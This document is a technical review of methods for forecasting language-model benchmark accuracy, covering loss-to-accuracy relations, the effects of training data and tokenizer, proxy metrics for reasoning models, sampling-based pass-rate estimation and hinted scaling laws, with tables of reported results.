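| Benchmark | Task average | Logistic curve | Past accuracies only | Past accuracies and token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
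| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

About 90% of the improvement over logistic curves came from using a flexible network and the run's own accuracies. The token probabilities added the other 10%, or roughly 0.15 points. A version given the average probability instead of the separate ones did no better than the version with past accuracies alone. The results support the argument about averaging, but the effect is small. On BoolQ, even the full network was off by more than 5 points, so a flexible method doesn't make a noisy task predictable.

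The 66 tasks are also less varied than they may appear, because 57 of them are subjects of MMLU. This doesn't explain the network's advantage, which grows slightly when the ten benchmarks are given equal weight, with errors of 1.8 and 3.6 points. But it weakens Hu and colleagues' finding that the network forecast 13 randomly chosen tasks, withheld from training, just as well as the others. In a typical draw, about 11 of the 13 would be MMLU subjects, and the network had trained on dozens of similar ones.

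A developer can't use this method to decide whether to start a large run, because it needs accuracies from the first fifth of that run. It may be more useful for deciding which of several runs to continue. Hu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice tasks and included none of the 13 tasks classified earlier as inverse or trendless. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a network can forecast the curves that simple formulas fit worst.

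## Whether equal loss means equal ability across models

A forecaster who trains a series of small models of increasing size keeps the design, training data and tokenizer fixed, so the curve from loss to accuracy has to hold only within that family. For the curve to apply across models from different developers, or models trained on different data, two models with the same loss must have about the same accuracy despite those differences.

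Whether they do may depend on the loss, because two models can have the same validation loss but different losses on correct answers.

### Compression and benchmark scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that validation loss is closely related to average benchmark scores across models from many developers. The paper describes loss as compression because a program can use a language model's predictions to store text in fewer bits, and the number of bits needed equals the model's total negative log-likelihood. Dividing that number by the number of characters gives bits per character, which for English is almost the same as bits per byte.

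One study tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks and measured their loss on text suited to each subject: recent web pages for knowledge and common sense, GitHub code for programming, and research papers for mathematics. The correlation between average loss and average score was −0.93, and scores were typically 3.1 points away from the fitted straight line. The relation also held on individual benchmarks, with correlations of −0.95 on TriviaQA, −0.89 on MMLU and −0.88 on HellaSwag.

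This average can include at most 19 of the 31 models, because Huang and colleagues tested the specialised code and maths models only in their own subjects. Those 19 range from 6 to 72 billion parameters, so much of the correlation comes from large models beating small ones. If each model has an error of 3.1 points and the errors are independent, two models with the same loss will typically differ by about 4.4 points (3.1 × √2). Loss is therefore accurate enough to separate a weak model from a strong one, but often not to choose between close competitors.

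The correlation also depends on the choice of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues used web pages to predict maths scores, or code to predict knowledge scores.

Some models scored higher than their loss implied. In mathematics, these were the three Qwen models. A test for memorised text suggested that their training data had included problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set, so Huang and colleagues left the models out of the maths fit. That was reasonable, but the relation can still fail for any developer who trains on material resembling the benchmarks. In programming, the DeepSeek-Coder models also consistently scored higher than their loss implied, but the researchers could only guess at a similar cause.

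Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the programming comparison with newer code models and found no clear relation. They suspected that answer formatting was distorting the scores. For example, the testing software could extract no code from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers on MBPP+. They briefly trained every model on up to 4,995 examples in the right format, stopping once the share of answers with no extractable code fell to about 1%. StarCoder2-3B then had one such answer.

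After this training, bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the average score. A straight line on this scale means that each equal fall in loss multiplies the score by the same factor, so the line fits only over a narrow range of losses. The fit was weaker for single tasks, such as repairing code, than for the average. The result supports using validation loss as a guide to programming ability, but only after extra training that changed the models' scores.

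### The effect of training data

Public models mostly learn from broad mixtures of web pages, books and code, which may help explain why their losses are comparable. Models trained on a single collection of text are a harder test. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test what changes the relation between validation loss and loss on correct answers. They varied one factor at a time, including training data, tokenizer, model size and architecture.

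Training data had by far the largest effect. The table gives some of the results for models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training. Llama is a transformer, the usual design for language models, while Mamba is a different design that keeps a running summary of the text. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and The Pile mixes many kinds of text. Each loss is an average over five collections of text or five benchmarks.

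| Training text | Architecture | Validation loss | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

Two Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and one on C4, have the same validation loss, but their losses on the benchmarks' correct answers differ by 0.74. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest validation loss, partly because The Pile is one of the five validation texts, but their loss on correct answers is much higher than that of the FineWeb-Edu models.

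MMLU accounts for over four-fifths of the gap between those two Llama models. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 2.24 on it, while the model trained on C4 had a loss of 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA. Models with the same validation loss can therefore have different strengths, and an average over benchmarks depends on which ones the tester includes.

Architecture had a smaller effect. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but on ARC-Easy's correct answers Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. Changing the tokenizer, model size, context length or learning rate barely affected the curves. One group of public models did not follow the curves, possibly because those models use the same parameters to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens.

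These results are evidence against using validation loss to compare models trained on different data, a problem Lourie, Hu and Cho had also found when they changed the validation text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treated loss on correct answers as the outcome, so their results aren't evidence against using that loss. They also didn't test whether models with the same loss on correct answers have the same accuracy. In one of their examples, a Mamba model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge never rose above chance, although its loss followed a smooth curve.

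### From one loss to another, and then to accuracy

The curves in that study come from Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. They trained 528 models on six collections of text, with 88 models for each, and found that a shifted power law relates one loss to another:

L₁ − E₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ

L₀ and L₁ are the two losses, and E₀ and E₁ are the lowest values they could reach with unlimited parameters and data. K and κ are fitted constants. The two losses can come from one model tested on two texts, or from two models of the same size trained on equal amounts of different text.

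The published constants allow a comparison between a model trained on FineWeb-Edu and one trained on StarCoder, a collection of program code. Suppose the first has a training loss of 2.97. The fitted curves then give:

| | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on StarCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on its own training text | 2.97 | 1.48 |
| Loss on correct HellaSwag answers | 3.05 | 4.03 |

Code is easier to predict than prose, so StarCoder, which was trained on code, has half the training loss of models trained on prose. But it is much worse at continuing a description of an everyday scene. The models' training losses can be compared only after correcting for the text each was trained on.

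Brandfonbrener and colleagues used such curves to predict how a 3.3-billion-parameter model would do after training on a new dataset. They assumed that a developer had already trained a large model on another dataset but had trained only eight small models on the new one. Using the large model's training loss, they predicted the new model's loss on correct answers with an average error of 1.6% on HellaSwag and 10.2% on ARC-Easy. Extrapolating from compute with the eight small models alone gave errors of 1.7% and 14.3%, so the large model's loss helped noticeably only on ARC-Easy.

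In an appendix to the same paper, Brandfonbrener and colleagues plotted accuracy against training loss and found a separate curve for each collection. When they used the loss on correct answers instead, models from all six collections fell roughly on one curve. The training data seemed to affect accuracy mainly by changing the loss on correct answers.

This is good evidence for the proxy, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities models give to wrong answers, which could have produced a separate curve for each collection of training data. But the researchers judged the agreement by eye, found no formula that fitted the curve well, and saw possible exceptions at high losses on HellaSwag and SciQ, a set of science questions. Every model also had the same design and tokenizer, so the single curve covers changes in training data but not all the other ways in which developers' models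 differ.

### The same loss with different internal representations

Two models can also differ in ability when their training data and validation loss are the same. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this with artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in hidden words until the loss was close to that minimum, then tested how well the models' internal representations supported other tasks.

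In the test, called a linear probe, the researchers froze a model and trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's internal numbers. The tasks in the table are to identify hidden grammatical categories in sentences from a randomly generated grammar. The adversarial model had an extra training objective meant to worsen its performance on other tasks without changing its loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose internal representation is just the list of correct word probabilities.

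| Model | Training loss | Accuracy on task A (%) | Accuracy on task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy. In other experiments, accuracy kept improving after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

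Liu and colleagues trace the differences to flatness, or how little the loss rises when a model's parameters change slightly. They prove that under certain conditions the random variation in ordinary training steps moves a model towards flatter solutions even after it has reached the minimum loss. On a third task, the adversarial model was less than half as flat as the normal one by their measure, and 5.5 points less accurate.

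The lookup table is a less serious problem for the benchmarks in this report, because testing software scores them from a model's output. If two models give every text the same probability, they have the same loss on correct answers and the same accuracy on multiple-choice questions, even if their internal numbers differ. Liu and colleagues' results matter more when a developer plans to train a model further, because two models with the same loss may improve by different amounts.

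### Ranking reasoning models

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested losses on a more varied group of models. The 18 reasoning models had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and came from six families, with six post-training recipes. The six benchmarks were AIME 2025 and HMMT (competition mathematics), GPQA and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and USACO (competitive programming).

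The researchers wanted to rank the 18 models without having them solve any problems. They took worked solutions from three strong models, which they call experts, and measured how well each of the 18 predicted the last 1,000 tokens of each solution. They kept solutions with wrong final answers, since real experts also make mistakes.

The loss on a token depends only on the probability the model gives that token, but the model's predictions contain more information. Suppose the model gives the expert's next token a probability of 0.2 and the most probable token 0.5. The loss is 1.61. The expert's token also ranks second, which puts it in the top five but not first, and its probability is 0.3 lower than the top token's. Patel and colleagues calculated ten such measures and averaged each in eight ways, for instance by giving more weight to rare tokens or to those where the model was uncertain,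 to produce 80 statistics.

They compared these statistics with two existing methods. One was the loss on FineWeb, a collection of general web text. The other was rBridge, developed by Koh and colleagues, which multiplies the loss on each token of an expert's solution by the probability the expert gave that token, so tokens the expert was sure of count for more. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy, with signs set so that higher is better.

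| Method | Average over six benchmarks | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 | 0.25, 0.54 |
| rBridge | 0.33 | 0.13, 0.55 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 | 0.42, 0.64 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 | 0.68, 0.86 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | 0.81 | 0.73, 0.88 |

To get the last three rows, Patel and colleagues repeatedly chose or fitted the method on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two. They fitted it to a random 60% of the models but tested it on all 18.

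The web-text loss did far worse here than in the study by Huang and colleagues, but the models were also very different. Huang and colleagues excluded models with post-training because those models are no longer trained to predict arbitrary text. All 18 models here are reasoning models, which have had post-training. The benchmarks were also harder, and the web text didn't match their subjects. If Patel and colleagues averaged the web-text loss per token, it would be even less comparable across model families, which usually have different tokenizers.

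Poor results for web text don't show that the loss on correct solutions also fails. The closest of the 80 statistics to that loss is the ordinary, unweighted loss on the experts' solutions. Even when Patel and colleagues used all the accuracy scores to pick the best single statistic, its average correlation was only 0.62, so the unweighted loss can't have done better. On these models, the loss on one written solution is at best a moderate guide to accuracy.

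The correlation of 0.81 may overstate how well the learned combination would rank unfamiliar models. The fit had already used scores on the other four benchmarks from about 11 of the 18 models in each test, and a model that does well on four reasoning tests will probably do well on two more. A stricter test would exclude every score of the ranked models from the fit and compare the method with a ranking by average accuracy on the other benchmarks.

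### Choosing data and following a training run

Patel and colleagues also applied the statistics to the 25 training collections in DataDecide. They used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to try to predict which collections would produce the most accurate 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The best statistic was the share of an expert's tokens that were among a model's five most probable, with common tokens weighted more heavily. It ranked over 85% of pairs of collections correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute, and did better than rBridge at almost every compute budget. Ranking the small models by accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to match it.

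But the 85% figure is for the best of 80 statistics, chosen after the results were known. A developer would have to choose a statistic beforehand, and the best one for this task wasn't the best for ranking reasoning models or forecasting a particular benchmark.

The third experiment followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, during training. Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps to relate accuracy to a chosen statistic, then predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. They made the same prediction from web-text loss and from the number of steps, which served as a measure of compute. The table gives some of the errors in percentage points.

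| Benchmark | Chosen statistic | Loss on web text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The statistic had the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks. Its average error was lower largely because the other methods missed by around 10 points on a few tests where it did not. The comparison leaves out loss on correct answers, the proxy used in two-step forecasts, so it doesn't show that the new statistics are better than that proxy.

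The experiment also appears to use the statistic's measured value at the final checkpoint, which a forecaster wouldn't have. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the statistics themselves to about four times the training compute, with an average error of 3% of each statistic's range. All these forecasts come from a single 7-billion-parameter design. The researchers didn't test mixture-of-experts models or tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and they leave open how much harm weaker expert solutions would do to the method.

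### Bits per byte and the tokenizer

Comparisons between families usually use bits per byte, on the assumption that it removes the effect of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* argues that it doesn't. Bits per byte is the product of two quantities that both depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

Consider models that have learned nothing and give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. With V tokens, each prediction costs log₂ V bits. The bytes per token in the last two rows are invented, but realistic for English:

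| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 32,768 | 15 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The model with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens looks more than twice as good as the one with 256, although neither has had any training. This advantage comes from the tokenizer. Developers build a vocabulary from common pieces of text, so a random choice among those pieces is more likely to produce English than a random choice among bytes. On a large sample of English web text, the lowest value for untrained models came at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

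The same thing happens with the loss on correct answers. For untrained models on MMLU in the letter format, bits per byte varied from 4.34 to 10.00 with the size of the vocabulary, while accuracy stayed at 23%.

Trained models provide a more practical test. The paper uses a released set of models that share one design and were trained on the same documents, but with 85 different tokenizers. It compares the models' benchmark scores with their bits per byte on the benchmarks' questions and reference answers. A useful proxy would have a strongly negative correlation with scores. The correlation was −0.30 on GSM8K, −0.28 on HumanEval, −0.22 on the programming set MBPP and 0.02 on the grammar test BLiMP.

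These models were all fairly similar, so noise must explain some of the weakness of the correlations. The spread of scores between tokenizers was 1.2 to 2.4 times the variation between repeated runs. If both figures are standard deviations and the spread includes the noise, noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation to between about 0.55 and 0.91. The observed correlations are weaker than that, and BLiMP, which had the least noisy scores, had the weakest correlation.

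*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* explains the gap by splitting the loss on a multiple-choice answer into two parts:

loss on the correct answer = −log₂(total probability of the options) − log₂(probability among the options)

Loss on the correct answer has two parts. The first depends on the total probability the model gives to all the options, which does not affect accuracy. The second depends on the correct option's share of that total. Suppose one model gives the options a total probability of 0.04, half of it on the correct answer. Its loss is 4.6 + 1.0 = 5.6 bits. Another model gives them a total of 0.50, with 40% of that on the correct answer, so its loss is 1.0 + 1.3 = 2.3 bits. The second model has less than half the loss, but it gives the correct option a smaller share of the total.

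In 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mainly affected the part of the loss that reflects how likely a model is to answer with any of the options. This held on all four benchmarks, in both answer formats and in both sets of models. The letter-format results are weak evidence because every model was at chance, which left little variation in ability. In the answer-text format, the part of the loss that reflects choosing the correct option from among the others accounted for 3% to 46% of the difference in bits per byte.

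Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the tokenizer hardly affects the relationship between one loss and another. But an advantage from the tokenizer can lower both losses together and leave the curve between them unchanged. This doesn't affect a forecast within one ladder, where every model has the same advantage. It matters when someone interprets a small difference in bits per byte between two model families as a difference in ability.

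### Changes during post-training

Post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant or a reasoning system, can also separate the loss on correct answers from accuracy. Suppose a model answers the question about the Earth's core before and after it learns to explain its reasoning first (the numbers are invented):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "iron" straight after the question | 0.200 | 0.0020 |
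| Total probability of the other options | 0.300 | 0.0005 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Probability among the options | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The correct answer is now much more likely relative to the other options, but its loss has almost quadrupled because the model would normally begin with an explanation. Training a model to reply with only a short answer could lower the loss without improving the model's choice.

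On tests with written answers, such as coding tests, post-training might double the share of a model's programs that pass while making the one reference program less probable. Changing the loss formula can't fully solve this. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* proves that a score that is always best for a model that gives every text exactly the right probability can't also ignore differences between texts that earn the same mark.

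Accuracy can also change for superficial reasons, as it did when Xuyang and colleagues taught code models to format their answers. A curve fitted before post-training to predict accuracy from loss may therefore be wrong after it, even for the same model.

Within a single post-training run, a suitable measure can still track accuracy. Patel and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B, on five of their benchmarks. The statistics they had chosen for having smooth curves had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy. Those checkpoints share a tokenizer, a starting model and a training recipe, all of which can differ between two developers' finished models.

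## Whether accuracy can be forecast from models that score near zero

On tests where a model writes its own solution, small models may fail every problem, leaving no accuracy trend to extrapolate. In the Delphi suite, Marin found that models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations scored near chance, although the underlying probabilities were improving smoothly. A two-step forecast would use those probabilities, measured as the loss on correct answers, but that loss is harder to define for written solutions. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to measure progress in small models, such as sampling enough answers to catch rare successes or showing the models part of the solution.

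### One reference text among many correct ones

A maths problem may have a single correct number, but a model usually reaches it after writing many lines of reasoning. Loss on that number, measured straight after the question, leaves out the reasoning that would make the number probable, while loss on a complete reference solution covers only one of the many texts that would be marked correct.

Suppose a reference solution has 100 tokens and a model gives each one a probability of 0.9. The whole solution has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If 10,000 different correct solutions each have that probability, the model solves the problem 27% of the time. A second model gives each token of the reference solution a probability of 0.95 but never produces any other correct solution. Its loss on the reference solution is about half as large, but it solves the problem only 0.6% of the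 time.

A model can write the same text as different sequences of tokens, each with its own probability. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the string "123", which GPT-4's tokenizer can build from one, two or three tokens. The probability of one sequence therefore doesn't give the full probability of writing the answer.

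Loss also depends on the style of the reference text, which can make it a poor proxy for accuracy. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) measured a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on the reference texts of several reasoning benchmarks. Where the model found the texts improbable, the loss was at least as noisy as accuracy. Replacing the references with reasoning written by a much stronger model reduced the average loss by 74.7% across five benchmarks. Part of that drop may have come from length, because long explanations contain many easily predicted words. In another set of reference solutions, stock phrases such as "I hope it is correct" made the loss a worse predictor of accuracy.

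The rBridge paper used its weighted loss to relate a 1-billion-parameter model's score to the accuracy of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models after the same amount of training. The average error on held-out points was 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. But fitting the relation required accuracies from the large models, so it can't forecast a developer's first run at that size. rBridge also ranked finished reasoning models poorly, and Patel and colleagues ranked them better using statistics computed over expert solutions.

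### What 100 failures can hide

Forecasters could avoid reference texts by measuring the success rate itself, but ordinary tests are too coarse for this. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives:

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
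| 1 in 100 | 37% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 30,000 |

If a model goes from 1 success in 10,000 attempts to 1 in 1,000, a test of 100 attempts will probably record no successes either before or after this tenfold improvement. Pooling attempts across problems helps a little. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, 64 attempts at each of 256 problems would produce about 1.6 successes on average.

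### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University therefore let the number of attempts depend on the problem. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until r of them pass the test. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and usually capped the number of attempts at 100,000.

Stopping so early biases the estimate upwards, because a lucky early success gives a very high value. With r = 1, the average estimate is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which is about nine times too high for a true rate of 1 in 10,000. Waiting for a second success reduces the bias to a factor of about two. Using the same measure for the small models and the target removes only part of the bias, because its size changes with the success rate.

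Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. The first series learned from program code and the second from code mixed with general text. They fitted the formula

success rate = e^(−c/N^α)

to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the largest. This has the same form as the direct law for accuracy, with model size N in place of compute. They fitted it once to the average success rate and once to each problem separately. Date Understanding asks questions about calendar dates, and Emoji Movie asks for the film that a string of emojis describes.

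| Test | Measured (%) | Forecast from the average (%) | Forecast from separate problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990 | 6.550 | 5.987 |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279 | 5.191 | 4.402 |
| Date Understanding | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The first forecast in the last column has a relative error of only 0.05%, but this is partly luck, since the other three errors in that column are 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%. The extrapolation was also short, because the target model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model used in the fit. Still, the results show that success rates well below 1% can follow a usable trend.

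The separate forecasts also relied on loss, which sampling was meant to replace. Some problems were so hard that the small models produced too few successes to fit a curve. For these, Hu and colleagues forecast the loss on the reference answer, then converted it into a success rate using the relation they had measured on easier problems. They consider loss useful but think it can't determine accuracy without measured successes.

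Sampling didn't make every task predictable. Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately unusual patterns that a model must learn from examples in the prompt. On three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the early points would have been too low. This may be because a model contains two ways of solving a task and the better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on this idea fitted more closely, but it had more constants, and Hu and colleagues call their check of the explanation superficial.

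The method also takes a lot of compute when answers are long. Making 100,000 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, could produce 192 billion tokens for a single model. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice questions either, because lucky guesses would hide the rare cases in which a small model can solve the problem.

### Pass rates against reference likelihood

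Measuring the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution takes far less compute than measuring how often it succeeds when successes are rare. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how well this probability predicts pass rates. They used eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several stages of training, on 128 problems from each of GSM8K and MATH. They tried to predict the largest model's pass rate at k at the end of training, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

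They compared three formulas. Two predict −ln(pass rate) from compute, or from model size and data. The third is

−ln(pass rate) = ξ + K × (−ln G)^κ

where G is the average probability of the reference solutions, and ξ, K and κ are constants fitted separately for each k. G isn't the same as the average loss on correct answers. If two solutions have losses of 20 and 60, their average loss is 40, but −ln G is 20.7, because the more probable solution dominates the average.

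All three formulas forecast about equally well. The reference formula was slightly better than the compute formula for small k and slightly worse for large k. Its constants were much more stable on GSM8K, where they stayed about the same even when Schaeffer and colleagues fitted only models with roughly 100,000 times less compute than the target. The constants of the other two formulas stabilized only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's compute. The reference formula lost this advantage on MATH, where its exponent was stable over a factor of about 100, compared with about 1,000 for the exponent on compute.

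This stability is encouraging for two-step forecasts, but it concerns only the second step. The test appears to use the target's actual reference probability. A forecaster would know the target's compute in advance but would have to predict that probability.

Even a formula that fits well can have implausible constants when most models score near zero. For single attempts on GSM8K, the compute formula has a constant term of about 2, which would cap accuracy at e⁻², or 14%. In the formula with model size and data, the term is 3.87, which would cap it at 2%. Neither ceiling is a believable limit for larger models. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9%, though its training data differed from Pythia's.

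Allowing up to 10,000 attempts removed the constant term on GSM8K and made the trend steeper. But a forecast of success within 10,000 attempts doesn't show how often the first attempt will work. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open why the probability of one solution tracks success when many other solutions are valid. They also ask whether this relation would hold if developers optimised for that probability. For instance, training on text that resembles the reference solutions could raise their probability without making a model much better at solving problems.

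### Giving small models part of the solution

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier until small models can solve some of it. They turn each benchmark into a series of versions with a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a reference solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% of it.
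- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random share of the words. At H = 0.3, 30% remain visible.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token as the small model writes.

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Logit mixing uses

mixed logit = small model's logit + H × teacher's logit

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The small model gives the right token a logit of 0 and the wrong one a logit of 2, so it samples the right one 12% of the time. The teacher gives the right token 4 and the wrong one 0. Adding half the teacher's logits to the small model's (H = 0.5) makes both logits 2, which raises the chance of sampling the right token to 50%. Adding all of them (H = 1) makes the logits 4 and 2, and the chance rises to 88%.

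For truncation and masking, van Adrichem and colleagues removed the final answer from the solutions so that a model couldn't copy it. They had stronger models write new reference solutions for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many fields. They then checked these new solutions and found the answer in 4 of 600 for AIME and 2 of 1,760 for HLE.

On the Delphi ladder, accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

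The forecast comes from a joint law in compute C and hint level H:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−z))), where z = β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃

F is a floor for models that can't yet do the task, while A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve. The ratio β₂/β₁ is an exchange rate, the number of tenfold increases in compute that one unit of hint is worth. An invented example with β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6, β₃ = −44 and limits of 0 and 100% shows how this works:

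| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.8% | 27% | 88% |
| 10²² | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

If noise hides the unhinted scores of the two smaller models, the hinted columns still show how much compute and hints each help. Setting H to 0 then gives the forecast of 50% for the largest model. This works only if hints substitute for compute at the same rate throughout, so that a model's advantage with hints carries over to the original test. The measured rate was close to constant for logit mixing but less so for masking and truncation, especially near the floor.

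A hint also has to reveal differences between models that fail without it. Van Adrichem and colleagues demonstrate this with a useless hint that gives the correct answer with probability H. A model with unhinted accuracy a then has a hinted accuracy of H + (1 − H) × a. All models with a = 0 have the same curve, so the hinted scores add no information to the original scores. Treating repeated attempts as a hint, with each doubling of the number of attempts k as one unit, generally improved on a standard fit but did worse than averaging the masking and truncation forecasts.

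### The forecast for the largest Delphi model

Logit mixing on the Delphi ladder used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher, which has the same tokenizer as the Delphi models. The teacher's prompt presented the reference solution as its own earlier answer, then asked it to solve the problem another way. The joint law, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, predicted the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points. The standard fit to unhinted scores had given a prediction 13 points too low.

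Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the hinted forecast with nine different cut-offs for the small models. The average error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, which occurred when the biggest fitted model was trained with 0.03% of the target's compute. These figures depend on averaging three training runs at each budget below 10²³. With a single run at each of the original budgets, the average error was 10.2 points, so hinted forecasts still need to control seed noise.

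The two-step method, fitted only to the small Delphi models, missed by 16 to 24 points. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried adding eleven stronger models from other developers to fit the accuracy curve, but long extrapolations of bits per byte were still inaccurate. Because the target lay on a steep part of the curve, small errors in bits per byte became large errors in accuracy. A developer building the strongest model yet also wouldn't have stronger outside models to use.

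Masking and truncation need only a reference solution and a changed prompt, but they helped the small Delphi models less. Under truncation, models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained the entire solution. When the target model used more than ten times the training compute of the largest model in the fit, masking forecasts were much too low and truncation forecasts much too high. The average of the two forecasts was more accurate because their errors cancelled, which may not happen on another benchmark.

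### Why the standard fit misses in both directions

*Hinted Scaling Laws* reports two standard fits that miss the largest Delphi model's accuracy in opposite directions. The fit to every budget up to 10²⁰ operations predicts an accuracy 13 points too low. The fit shown in one of the paper's figures uses only the three smallest budgets, up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, and its prediction is too high.

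A standard fit can miss in either direction because tiny differences near zero determine its slope. The table shows what happens when an S-shaped curve with limits of 0 and 100% passes through two invented scores:

| Score at 3 × 10¹⁸ | Score at 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Forecast at 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 95% |

The unhinted Delphi models below 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, so all three cases are within the range of real scores. Adding more models from the flat part probably made the fitted curve too shallow, which changed the forecast from too high to too low.

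### How far the result extends

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested finished Qwen and Gemma models on AIME and HLE, using the average of the masking and truncation forecasts. Including Delphi, the median error fell from 21 points with a standard fit to 4.3 with hints. In the main results, the hinted forecast for the largest model was better than the standard one in 17 of 19 cases. In the most extreme case, a standard curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% on AIME for a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast missed by 3 points.

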